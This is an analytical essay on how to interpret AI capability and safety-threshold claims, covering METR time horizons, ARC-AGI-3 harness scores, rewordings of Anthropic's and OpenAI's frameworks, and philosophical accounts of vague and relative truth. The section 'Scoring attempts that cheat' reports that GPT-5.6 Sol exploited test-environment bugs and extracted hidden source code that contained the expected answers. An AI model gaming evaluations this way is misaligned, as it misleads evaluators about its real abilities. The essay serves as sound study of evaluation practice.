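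On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). "Claude Opus 4.5 can do one-hour tasks" is therefore true if "can" means succeeding half the time and false if it means succeeding four times in five. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the model succeeds on about 71% of one-hour tasks, so the claim is true only if the required success rate is no higher than that. METR (2026) later measured the model again on a larger set of tasks, but for any model whose success rate falls as tasks get longer, the two readings will disagree at some task length.

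Neither the 50% nor the 80% success rate suits every purpose. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors warned against assuming that people can hand over every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon. Some tasks are so hard to check, and mistakes in them are so serious, that they are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 98% gives a horizon of about 22 seconds, but that number is unreliable. The curve has only two parameters, so even the 80% figure isn't fully independent of the 50% one. The author estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If a framework required 99% reliability, METR's tests couldn't show whether a model met the requirement.

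A 50% success rate could mean that the model always succeeds on half of the tasks or that it succeeds on half of its attempts at each task. METR says its own time horizons fall "somewhere in between". On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The difference matters to anyone who can try again. If the model had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, ten attempts would almost guarantee success on any task. Suppose instead that it behaves as GPT-5 did, always solving a third of the tasks and always failing another third, and that it succeeds on half of its attempts at the rest. It still succeeds on half of its first attempts overall, but ten attempts at each task raise the share it completes only to about 67%, because retrying doesn't help with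 the third it always fails. A threshold meant to catch misuse should therefore give both the share of targets on which the model can succeed and its success rate on each.

### Scoring attempts that cheat

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's 50% horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

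| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | "Sol can do 24-hour tasks half the time" |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | False |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | True |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | True |

The verdicts in the last column take the estimates at face value, which METR advises against. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Sol's rank also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

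Counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring how often the model will do a job as instructed. Harding and Sharadin's account suggests leaving out the cheating attempts, because a model that looks up the answer isn't trying to do the task. But excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and put the upper end of the range around the 71-hour figure at 11,400 hours. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model has tried to do only a narrow range of tasks.

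Counting cheating as success is indefensible when measuring programming skill. For a cybersecurity threshold, however, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is some evidence of the relevant ability. An evaluator could therefore reasonably count the same attempt as a failure on a programming test and as a warning sign in a cybersecurity assessment.

If Sol had attempted every task honestly, it would presumably have succeeded on some it cheated on and failed on others. Its horizon without cheating therefore probably lies between the lowest and highest figures, which is too wide a range to be of much use. METR still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

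### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and scores them on how few actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported best scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapter and the reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness.

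At Astra's launch, OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. This is true of its 99.9% score with the adapter, but not of its 62.7% score with the Standard harness. A widely repeated comparison set the 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra's score is still far higher, at 62.7% against 7.8%.

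ARC Prize sees one harness as suited to comparing models through the same minimal interface, and the other as suited to measuring how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence ought to be able to cope with the minimal interface. Harding and Sharadin would favour the adapter score as evidence of what Astra can do, since they recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best. Someone choosing a product would probably favour it too, because OpenAI uses these features in ChatGPT.

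With enough help from a harness, though, a test measures the harness and not the model. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup that let it write and run its own code, and described those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. One way to check for this problem is to give a weaker model the same help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The comparison is rough because Astra's headline scores come from different games, but it suggests that these features don't produce a near-perfect score by themselves.

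OpenAI found the two settings because it was puzzled that Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored so low. It examined Sol's attempts and found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. Developers have much more reason to investigate a disappointing score on a benchmark that customers watch than a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, which may spare them the cost of extra safeguards. An unsuitable setup could hide just as much ability on the second kind of test. A claim that a model "does not reach" a threshold is therefore weak unless the developer shows that it looked for such problems as hard as OpenAI did with the puzzle games.

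### What to fix before testing

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements of an evaluation, including the exact system version, how testers access it, its settings and tools, its token budget, the prompting method, the criteria for a good answer and the metric. A report can describe all of these after testing, but a safety framework has to specify some of them beforehand, just as it should specify how many systems count as "many" before the results are in.

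A framework can easily set the success rate, the share of targets and the scoring rule years ahead, but not the prompts and harnesses, because the best ones for a future model don't exist yet. It can instead fix a procedure for finding them. METR chooses its setup on a small set of practice tasks, where it also corrects spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Because the practice tasks are separate, METR can work hard on elicitation without tailoring the setup to the tasks that determine the result.

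An invented threshold for attacks on company networks could fix the values like this:

| Value | Wording in the framework |
|---|---|
| Version | The most capable version the developer has trained, without refusals or filters |
| Success rate | At least 1 attempt in 10 |
| Share of targets | At least half of the test networks |
| Effort | Up to a stated sum of money per attempt |
| Setup | The best that testers find on separate practice tasks, and no worse than the developer's own products |
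| Scoring | Attempts that tamper with the test count as failures, and the developer publishes their number |

If AISI's two networks were the whole test, and its testing satisfied the other rows, the April version of Mythos Preview would meet this threshold because it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on one network. If the framework required success on both networks, the May version would meet it but the April version would not. Readers who disagree with the verdict can identify the row they would change.

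I expect most of the argument to be about the success rate. One in ten is low for a product but reasonable for a dangerous capability, because a misuser may be able to try again. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single instance may be cause for concern. But if one success is enough to cross the threshold, nearly every model may cross it. The budget is also hard to set. If tokens get cheaper, a limit in money will stay realistic for longer than a limit in tokens, but it still has to reflect what a plausible attacker would spend.

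### When the framework is silent

If a framework uses the word "can" without specifying it further, its purpose still narrows the possible readings. A misuse threshold exists to trigger safeguards, so the relevant success rate is one that would make misuse worthwhile, and the relevant elicitation is what a determined misuser could achieve. That rules out requiring a 99% success rate or testing only with default settings. It doesn't settle whether the required rate is 10% or 50%, so "the model can do this" is a borderline case for a model that succeeds 30% of the time, as "many" was for five hardened systems. Supervaluationists and Williamson would again disagree about whether the claim has a truth value.

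This uncertainty affects positive and negative claims differently. A model that succeeds nearly every time meets the threshold under every interpretation. But no finite amount of testing can show that a model falls short under every interpretation, because the model would have to fail even with the best elicitation anyone could manage. A developer that expects to publish negative verdicts therefore has more to gain than its critics do from stating a success rate and elicitation budget, because testing can then support the claim that a model does not reach the threshold.

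Missing details also make some positive claims harder to check. OpenAI's announcement about Astra didn't include the number of attempts the browser and operating-system exploits took. Readers need that number if the threshold requires reliability, but not if one success is enough.

The writer of a report can avoid this problem by stating the test results and conditions instead of saying what a system "can" do. The sentence "The April checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each and no defenders on the network" is true whichever reading of "can" is right. If the framework also requires a verdict, the writer can add the success rate it depends on, as in "We count this as meeting the threshold because we require one success in ten."

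## Judging a claim when parties disagree or the threshold is rewritten

A developer that states the success rate and the budget tells readers what it counted, but they may still reject its verdict. The public release of the invented model M carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of severe harm. Its developer tolerates a risk of 1 in 100 and so calls M safe, while a critic who tolerates only 1 in 10,000 says it isn't.

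On the simplest version of contextualism, "safe" means safe by the speaker's own standard, and the developer and the critic have both spoken truly. The developer has asserted that the risk is at most 1 in 100, and the critic that it is more than 1 in 10,000. Each could accept the other's claim without giving up their own. The critic's "No" would then be as out of place as answering "I'm hungry" with "No, I'm not." But the two plainly disagree, so this account leaves something out. Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement.

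### Where the disagreement might lie

Contextualists can reply that the standard needn't be the speaker's own. Dan López de Sa suggested in 2008 that people who argue about whether something is funny assume their senses of humour are alike. At a regulator's hearing, the developer and the critic would presumably both mean "safe by the regulator's limit", so one of them would be wrong. The reply works less well when the parties know their standards differ.

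David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offered another answer in 2013, which they called metalinguistic negotiation. In an example they take from Peter Ludlow, people argue about whether Secretariat, a racehorse, belongs on a list of the greatest athletes. They all know how fast he ran and that he was a horse. They disagree about how the word "athlete" should be used, which matters because the word decides who gets the honour. In the same way, the developer and the critic agree that the risk is 1 in 1,000 but argue about whether such a risk should count as safe. Their argument matters because customers and insurers act on that word.

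One objection is that the critic would say she is talking about the model, not a word, and that the developer's claim is false. Defenders reply that people often negotiate over words without noticing.

Relativists take the critic's reaction at face value. MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) begins with someone who bites into an apple and says "Tasty." An objectivist thinks the speaker has described the apple. A contextualist thinks he has said that the apple pleases his own tastes or his group's. An expressivist thinks he has asserted nothing and has only shown that he likes it, as he could have by licking his lips. MacFarlane thinks each view is partly right and that relative truth can combine their advantages.

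An earlier draft, MacFarlane's *Three Grades of Truth Relativity* (2003), explains how this works. Everyone accepts that "You have been to China" is true or false only relative to a context of use, because "you" refers to different people on different occasions. On the orthodox view, once we know the context of use, a particular utterance of the sentence is true or false for everybody. MacFarlane adds a context of assessment, the situation of whoever is judging the utterance. Suppose someone says today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and nothing yet settles whether there will be. The utterance is neither true nor false when judged today, but when judged tomorrow it will be true if the fleets fight and false if they don't.

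We can adapt the contextualist truth condition for "safe" to show how this would work:

"M is safe", used in context c, is true as assessed from context a if and only if R(M, H_c, U_c) ≤ t_a

The speaker's context still sets the hazards and the use, but the person judging the claim now sets the tolerated risk. The developer's claim is true as assessed by the developer, because 1 in 1,000 is below 1 in 100, and false as assessed by the critic. The critic's denial is false as assessed by the developer and true as assessed by the critic. From any one standpoint, exactly one of them is right, so they really do disagree.

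The view is relativist in the sense that interests MacFarlane only if the standard comes from the assessor. If the developer's context fixed the tolerated risk for everyone who judged the claim, the claim would have a single truth value. MacFarlane still believes in an objective world that science can investigate, and he offers relative truth only for the parts of our talk that are less than fully objective.

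The drawback for someone checking a report is that there is no neutral verdict. A regulator judges whether the developer's claim was true by its own tolerance for risk, and the developer, applying a different tolerance, can reach a different answer.

### Didi, Naomi and Mary's million dollars

In 2004, Mark Richard defended relativism about ordinary gradable words with a case in which Mary wins a million dollars in a lottery. Didi is impressed and says Mary is rich. Naomi, to whom a million dollars isn't much, says in a separate conversation that Mary isn't rich at all. Richard thinks they disagree, and that contextualism can't explain how.

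The case is awkward for the negotiation account because two people who never speak to each other can't be negotiating how to use "rich". But someone who wants to keep truth non-relative can question whether Didi and Naomi disagree at all. If Didi was comparing Mary with most people and Naomi was comparing Mary with Naomi's own friends, each might accept the other's remark once she heard the comparison. Richard's defenders can answer that Didi might still insist that anyone with a million dollars is rich, whoever Naomi's friends are. But by then Didi knows how much money Mary has and what Naomi's standard is, so the remaining dispute seems to be about which standard to use.

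MacFarlane's discussion of objectivism suggests why "rich" is a weaker case than "tasty". An objectivist, he notes, can allow the threshold for a word to vary with context, provided that the underlying ranking doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. Didi and Naomi would agree on who has more money than whom, whereas Silk's cake eaters might not agree even on the ranking. (In the 2003 draft he did explore relativism for Lewis's shifting standards too, so he didn't regard the question as closed.)

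"Safe" can work either way. The developer and the critic of M agree on every comparison and differ only over the cut-off, so they can express their disagreement without relative truth. Both accept that the risk is 1 in 1,000, and they can argue about whether that is tolerable. In other cases people weigh harms differently, as they may when deciding whether GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor. Those cases are closer to "tasty", and relativism is more useful there. But people who disagree about cake can each eat what they like, whereas releasing a model exposes the critic to the risk too.

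### The argument over "AGI"

In September 2026, a dispute arose over whether GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Asked whether Astra marked its arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. ARC Prize, which had just published Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on its benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

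Taken literally, these statements don't conflict. Declining to claim something is different from denying it, and Brockman reported a belief and hedged the part about Astra. Both could be right even if they meant the same thing by "AGI". The conflict is between the views readers took from them, namely that Astra is AGI and that its test results don't show this.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed sorting such disputes by having the parties stop using the contested word and see whether they still disagree about anything. Without the word "AGI", nobody disputes the two scores or that OpenAI's features for managing context account for the difference. ARC Prize thinks an AGI ought to manage with a minimal interface, while someone else might let it use whatever software its developer provides. That is a disagreement about what "AGI" means, and running the benchmark again wouldn't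 settle it.

Other parts of the dispute are about facts. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On that definition, Brockman's belief is false unless Astra or another OpenAI system can do most such work better than people. The demonstrations Axios describes include laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return, which are two kinds of work among thousands. Axios also says it remains to be seen how well Astra does such tasks in practice without critical errors. Testing these systems on a broad sample of jobs could narrow the question, although "most" would still have borderline cases.

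Leaving the definition to users makes Brockman's belief harder to check. If he had the charter's definition in mind, that is a high bar, and the evidence Axios described doesn't establish that Astra meets it. If each user supplies a definition, some will call Astra AGI and others won't, and neither answer will show whether Brockman was right. The most useful question to ask him is what a system would have to fail at for him to stop calling it AGI.

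### How Anthropic reworded two thresholds

When a developer's framework defines a word, the parties have one text to argue about, but the developer can change it. In its February and August 2026 risk reports, Anthropic judged that its models did not meet its thresholds for automated AI research or for novel chemical and biological weapons. It reworded both thresholds between the two reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the framework behind the February report, covers systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. As a working test for AI research, Anthropic would treat the threshold as met once it judged that a model could produce as much AI progress in one year as two years between 2018 and 2024 had brought.

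Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the general description and replaces the working test. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if it determines that either of these holds:

- Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further. The new pace has to be double the one Anthropic would otherwise expect. It also has to be double the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

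Part of the reason was that the February test was ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken it to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic meant the rate of progress. In its example, a year's progress at the normal pace equals a ninefold increase in computing power, so a doubled pace would give about an 81-fold increase. If researchers became twice as productive and the yearly gain rose from ninefold to twentyfold, progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast, because 20 is roughly 9 to the power of 1.4.

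The February verdict might have depended on how the threshold was read. For its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which is a doubling. On the productivity reading, the median estimate put the model right at the threshold that Anthropic judged it not to meet. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the survey doesn't show that the verdict was false on that reading, but it gave readers who wrongly chose that reading some reason to think it was.

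The two tests can also give different results for the same model. Suppose AI progressed by an average of one unit a year from 2018 to 2024, and the fastest sustained pace without much AI help was 1.3 units. The February test then requires two units a year and the July test requires 2.6. A model that could raise the pace to 2.3 would meet the February test but might fail the July one. A model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff while a chip shortage held progress to 1.8 would fail the February working test but meet the July one.

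In May, Anthropic reworded its weapons threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". The February version covered systems that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new version covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. This means a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model for work that, with only the AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

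The new wording therefore asks for more help from the model and less harm from the weapon. Two invented models show that neither version is simply stricter:

| Invented model | February wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly speeds up an expert-backed team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace a missing specialist | Met | Not met |
| Can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not met | Met |

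A case like the one in the first row may have occurred. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the August report, in which Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give significant help but found that they did not meet the rewritten threshold. The February wording required significant help and also set a condition on how destructive the weapon could be, so the August finding doesn't settle whether the newer models would have crossed the old threshold.

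### Whether an old verdict can become false

Setting the date of each claim against each version of the weapons threshold gives four combinations, and Anthropic asserted only two of them:

| Claim | Judged by the February wording | Judged by the July wording |
|---|---|---|
| February: "our models do not meet it" | What Anthropic asserted | A question Anthropic had not yet posed |
| August: "our models do not meet it" | Left open | What Anthropic asserted |

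The rows also cover different models. Opus 4.6 was the most capable in February, and by August the report covered Mythos 5 and an even more capable internal model. Two "not met" entries don't show that Anthropic's models stayed below the same threshold for six months.

Whether the February claim can become false depends on what "the threshold" refers to. In 1968 a British newspaper could correctly report that a 19-year-old was too young to vote. Parliament lowered the voting age to 18 the following year, but that didn't make the report false. Likewise, if Anthropic's claim was about the wording then in force, rewriting the threshold can't make it false, though new evidence about Opus 4.6 could show that it had been false all along.

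On an undated web page, however, visitors may take "does not meet our threshold" to mean the current threshold. The sentence can then be true of a model in February and false in July if the threshold has changed, even though the model has not. Including the threshold's version number in the sentence prevents this.

A relativist might judge a claim by the assessor's version of the threshold. In August, Anthropic would then have to withdraw a claim it had made correctly in February if the claim failed under the July wording. This seems wrong for a claim that applies a written definition, for the same reason that the newspaper didn't owe anyone a correction.

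Relativism does better with the ambiguous test for AI research. Suppose that in February researchers had become twice as productive but progress had not doubled. If the text left open whether the test was about productivity or progress, "does not meet" was neither true nor false on the day. Judged from April, when Anthropic had chosen the progress reading, it was true. The sea battle case has the same pattern. A contextualist could reply that Anthropic meant the progress reading all along and only explained itself in April, which is how Anthropic describes the change. But on King's account of underspecified words, a speaker's intention counts only if a reasonable hearer could have recognised it, and Anthropic made the change because readers had pointed out that the language was unclear.

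### Rules that readers no longer take literally

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the new test for AI research, though he finds it harder to parse. He is more worried about the weapons threshold, because it now covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts, not other ways it might help. His larger complaint is that he still takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He would expect the company to rewrite or get around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. If a model fell technically short but was obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to catch, he would expect the company to act as if it had crossed.

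So a threshold claim gives him more information about how worried the company is than about where the model stands relative to a fixed line. He considers this a loss, even though he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made release decisions that seem good. Companies originally presented thresholds as advance commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that". Such a commitment is not worth much if a company can drop it whenever it judges the commitment mistaken, because people in a hurry to release a product can easily find mistakes in it.

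The timing of an earlier change shows why outsiders worry. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current policy's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later without that threshold, and set the bar at the work of large, top-tier teams. Anthropic noted only that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds. Its stated reason for rewriting the policy was that a developer that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful ones. An outsider can't tell from the dates whether the approaching threshold also played a part.

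There is still a good case for allowing revision. Mowshowitz himself argues that if companies could never relax their rules, they would write lax ones from the start. He wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a pending event prompts them, and he wants companies to make real sacrifices to follow a rule that now looks silly. Anthropic also argues that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Without revision, a company that wrote its thresholds before it understood the danger would have to either follow a bad definition or quietly ignore it. When a company publishes a revision, readers can at least compare the old definition with the new one.

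Anthropic's rules for changing the policy are mostly procedural. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Anthropic publishes the new version, with a log of changes, by the day it takes effect. For its separate list of safety goals, Anthropic promises to try to avoid lowering a goal simply because it can't meet it. The rules on policy changes include no similar promise about thresholds, and adding one would address much of Mowshowitz's complaint.

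### When the measuring instrument changes

A claim can also seem to become true or false even when the threshold stays the same. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026, it measured the same model on a larger set of tasks and got 5 hours 20 minutes. The claim that the model's horizon was "under five hours" was right by the first figure and wrong by the second.

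If the sentence meant "under five hours on METR's original tasks", it is still true, because the new tasks don't alter the old result. If it meant "under five hours on METR's current measure", it was true before January and false after, like the undated web page. The writer may instead have meant the length of task the model can really complete half the time, across the kinds of work METR's tasks are supposed to represent. On that reading, the sentence was either true all along or false all along, and METR's second estimate was new evidence about which. The evidence was weak, because the estimate shifted by only 31 minutes, while the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

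Suppose a safety framework had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of five hours or more. The developer would have had no such duty in December but would have had one in January. The safeguards exist because of what the model can do, and the developer would have learned at least a little about that, so the new duty would make sense even if it seemed unfair. Unlike in the case that worries Mowshowitz, the developer had no hand in this change. METR, which doesn't sell the model, replaced its tasks to measure long horizons better. If the developer could choose which set of tasks applied, it could keep the old one and stay eleven minutes under the threshold.

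## Keeping truth apart from evidence and precaution

When METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 again with new tasks, the evidence about the model changed, but the model did not. A developer can publish a true threshold claim based on poor evidence, or a false one after careful testing. It may also have to decide on safeguards before there is enough evidence to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

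### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR examined that argument in March and April, with access to some unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR graded the main claims separately on the quality of the reasoning, how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence, and whether METR agreed.

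METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It was persuaded by its own testing of Opus 4.6 and by months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR is right, Anthropic published a true conclusion in February without showing that it was true.

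It is harder to say whether Anthropic itself had warrant, because it knew more than it published. It gave METR further details, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 made, and METR found that these details pointed to a lower risk. But METR still needed the outside evidence before it could call the risk very low.

METR also agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, but it was unsure whether this was enough to make the risk low. Progress might speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction, with AI writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, but wanted to see an argument for it.

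Anthropic's autonomy tests had mostly become too easy to be informative, so its verdict depended mainly on its survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

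Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged them and then reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its summary of the survey, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR dropped this objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

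METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard. But following up only with people whose answers implied more risk can bias the result toward lower risk, because anyone who chose the lowest answer by mistake was not asked again. The survey's title also named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and in one table Anthropic asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". After its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

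Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, so readers may wonder how independent METR was. Anthropic removed nothing, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had not been published. METR wants future pre-publication checks to be limited to removing sensitive information.

### What a run of failures can show

Evidence that a model can't do something usually consists of failed attempts. Suppose testers give a model 20 independent attempts at an attack and all of them fail. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate that still gives the result a 5% chance is:

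(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. The tests leave open a success rate of up to about 14%, and at that rate someone who could try ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound falls slowly as the testers add attempts:

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
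| 29 | 9.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If a framework sets the threshold at a success rate of one in ten, 20 failures are not enough to rule out a crossing at this level of confidence, but 29 are.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Chen gives the example of an aircraft with three computers, each a backup for the others. If each one fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, all three fail together on 1 flight in a billion. If they share a flawed operating system, all three may fail together on 1 flight in 1,000. Similarly, if a faulty harness caused the model's first failure, it may have caused the other 19. The upper bound therefore applies only to the conditions the testers used, and better elicitation could produce a higher rate.

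### "Treated as High" and "cannot rule out"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but was "taking a precautionary approach". It had written that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, "does not reach" High.

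OpenAI's method explains the difference in wording. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack end to end, and operating consistently. It then chose a test with a pass mark for each skill. OpenAI described excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack and the other tests covered only part of what a real attack involves. A model that failed any test was therefore below High, but a model that passed all three might not have reached it.

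GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. It succeeded on 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The gap was much smaller on consistency, the skill on which OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex lacking. The test for consistency was CVE-Bench, a set of flawed web applications, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts and could easily be chance. OpenAI considered other evidence too, but if this test was decisive, "does not reach" was a confident way to describe GPT-5.2-Codex when it was so close to the pass mark.

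The statement that OpenAI "treated" GPT-5.3-Codex "as High" describes the company's conduct, so checking it means looking at the safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that, before release, a High system have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical system also needs them during development. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex with only its ordinary protections, the statement would have been false even if the model was High.

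"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and it can be true for very different reasons. A developer that has run no tests can't rule out much, whereas OpenAI used the phrase because the model had done so well. Its meaning also depends on the standard for ruling something out. If that standard is certainty, nobody can rule out anything about any model, so the phrase is informative only when it means that the probability is too high to ignore.

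On the day of the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). If the model fell short of High, his post was false, but the system card was still true. In September, OpenAI again wrote that it had "treated" the model as High.

### When precaution is worth its cost

Precaution can be reasonable even when a model has probably not crossed the threshold. Suppose a developer must decide whether to add safeguards. Let K be the loss from adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the extra loss from not adding them to a model that has crossed the threshold.

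| | The model has crossed | The model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 0 | K |
| Go without | L | 0 |

If P is the probability that the model has crossed, adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − P)K, and going without them has an expected cost of PL. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when:

(1 − P)K < PL, which is the same as P > K / (K + L)

If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as needless safeguards, the developer should treat the model as having crossed whenever the probability that it has crossed is above 5%.

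Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is High. Every High model passes the tests, but so do 40% of the models below High. If the model passes, the probability that it is High rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40), or about 22%. "This model is High" is then probably false, but the expected loss is 0.78 with safeguards and 4.1 without them. A developer that applies safeguards to ten models like this that pass should expect about eight false alarms, so they wouldn't show that its policy was wrong.

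The wording of Anthropic's survey also mattered under the 5% rule, because an answer of "less than 50%" could mean a probability above or below 5%. Twenty failed attempts may not be enough to bring the probability below 5% either. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely would still think, after 20 failures, that there was an 11% chance that the rate was one in ten or higher. It would take 28 failures to bring that chance below 5%. Someone who was less worried at the start would need fewer.

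The rule's trigger point depends on who estimates K and L. The developer bears much of K, through lost sales and annoyed customers, while the public bears most of L. If the developer counts only a tenth of the public's and its own losses, L falls from 19 to 1.9 and the rule triggers at 34%. The developer would then release the model in the example without safeguards.

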